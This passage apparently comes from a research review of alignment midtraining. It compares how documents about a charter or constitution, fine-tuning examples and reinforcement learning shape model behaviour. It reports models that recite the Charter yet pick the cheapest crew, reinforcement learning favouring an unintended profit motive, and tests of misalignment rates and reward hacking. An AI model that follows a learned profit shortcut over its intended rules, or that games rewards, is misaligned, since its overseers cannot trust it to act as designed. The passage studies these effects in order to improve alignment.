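Some of this gain came from worked examples in the midtraining documents. When the team replaced the worked examples for the two missing rules with general descriptions, both models gained less. In a separate run with Gemma 3 12B and the ambiguous fine-tuning data, removing the worked examples for every rule reduced Charter-following from 65% to 37%, compared with 22% for the control. General descriptions of good conduct had some effect on their own, but much less than when combined with worked examples.

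In a second invented setting, fine-tuning reduced the use of rules it left out. The models learned from documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which, for example, every line ends in two semicolons. Fine-tuning then demonstrated four of the language's rules and omitted four others. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%, while use of the omitted rules fell from 75% to 50%. The fine-tuning examples never contradicted the omitted rules, but they all avoided the features those rules cover, which may have taught the model to avoid them too.

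### When reinforcement learning comes last

The dispatch results were weaker when reinforcement learning replaced supervised fine-tuning. For these runs, the team midtrained the base version of Gemma 4 26B, added the resulting parameter changes to Google's post-trained version, and then rewarded correct answers on the ambiguous assignments. Without written reasoning, the Charter-midtrained model followed the Charter only about 8 points more often than the control, and both mostly chose the cheapest crew. The two models were not fully matched, because the control had 50 million tokens of midtraining and the Charter model had 190 million.

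When the models wrote out their reasoning, the midtrained model started with a moderate advantage, which shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. Sometimes it quoted phrases from the Charter in its reasoning that it could only have learned in midtraining, but still picked the cheapest crew.

Both motives led to the same answers, so the reward did not favour either. One possible explanation is that a model makes fewer mistakes when it compares prices than when it applies a list of rules in order. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward most reliably, so it could favour the simpler motive even though the designers did not intend it to.

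OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test with a more realistic training process. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of the documents that Tice and colleagues wrote. One version got the stories about aligned AIs, another got the stories about misaligned AIs, and a third got neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

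On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On most tests of chat behaviour, the models trained on the two kinds of documents scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained without them. On tests of agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning improved most of the chat scores whichever documents the model had seen. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly have made the subject of alignment more prominent for the model, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly.

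Kutasov and colleagues found that their effects lasted through reinforcement learning. They compared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution, and put all four through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. All four improved, and the three trained on the documents stayed ahead. This is compatible with OpenAI's result because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of conduct the documents described, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

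Reinforcement learning can also produce broad dispositions. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models on realistic scenarios, rewarding beneficial traits. Behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the subjects used in training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Developers may therefore not need to instil a disposition before post-training if post-training targets it directly.

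### Why 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens

The dispatch result looks like an extreme recency effect, but a learner that ignores order could also have switched motives. Take an ideal Bayesian learner that starts out a million times more confident in the Charter than in profit. Suppose that each motive gives a 95% probability to the crew it favours and 5% to the other. An ambiguous example leaves the odds unchanged. Each conflicting example divides them by 19, so after five of them the odds are

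1,000,000 / 19⁵ ≈ 0.4

and profit is already the more likely motive. The 164 conflicting examples were the only fine-tuning data that distinguished the two motives, and all of them pointed the same way.

The odds could start as low as a million to one only if the learner treated the midtraining documents as weak evidence about its own task. This is reasonable, since the documents describe what clerks elsewhere do, whereas the fine-tuning examples show the model's own answers. It would also explain how a model can recite the Charter without following it, because the model would have learned facts about the Charter from the documents and how to act from the examples.

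The learning rate also made the late data more powerful than their number suggests. The peak rate was 10⁻⁴ in fine-tuning and 10⁻⁵ in midtraining. The sum R (learning rate times share of the batch) gives a fairer comparison. Midtraining took about 1,450 steps, with Charter documents making up half of each batch, and fine-tuning took 512 steps with 2% conflicting examples. Both rates followed the same kind of curve, so the ratio is about

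(1,450 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.5) / (512 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.02) ≈ 7

The model saw 47,633 Charter documents four times each and the 164 conflicting examples twice each, a ratio of about 580 to 1. Measured by R, the documents had only seven times the weight of the examples. The comparison is rough, because midtraining changed all the parameters and fine-tuning changed only a small added set.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the elasticity theory and adds that examples whose targets are furthest from the aligned model's predictions produce the largest gradients and cause far more reversion than others. For a model that follows the Charter, the conflicting examples would be of this kind.

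Direct examples also had a large effect when they agreed with the documents. In Gemma 3 12B, 164 examples favouring the Charter raised the control model's score from 22% to 65%, the same score as training on 50 million tokens of Charter documents alone. Using both gave 88%. No run put the conflicting examples before the documents, so the experiments can't separate how much of the conflicting examples' effect came from being late or from being direct.

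Other evidence suggests that a training stage doesn't override earlier ones just because it comes later. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances models take on contested subjects such as abortion. Supervised fine-tuning set these stances, and three passes of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, barely changed them. This is probably because the two answers in a pair seldom take different stances in the widely used preference datasets the study trained on.

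Even late in training, examples of the right behaviour can have little effect. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down a chance to misbehave, in situations very similar to the test, but the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. The model already behaved well in most such cases, so it would probably have written much the same answers without this training. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. It fell to about 1% when the model was trained instead on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice.
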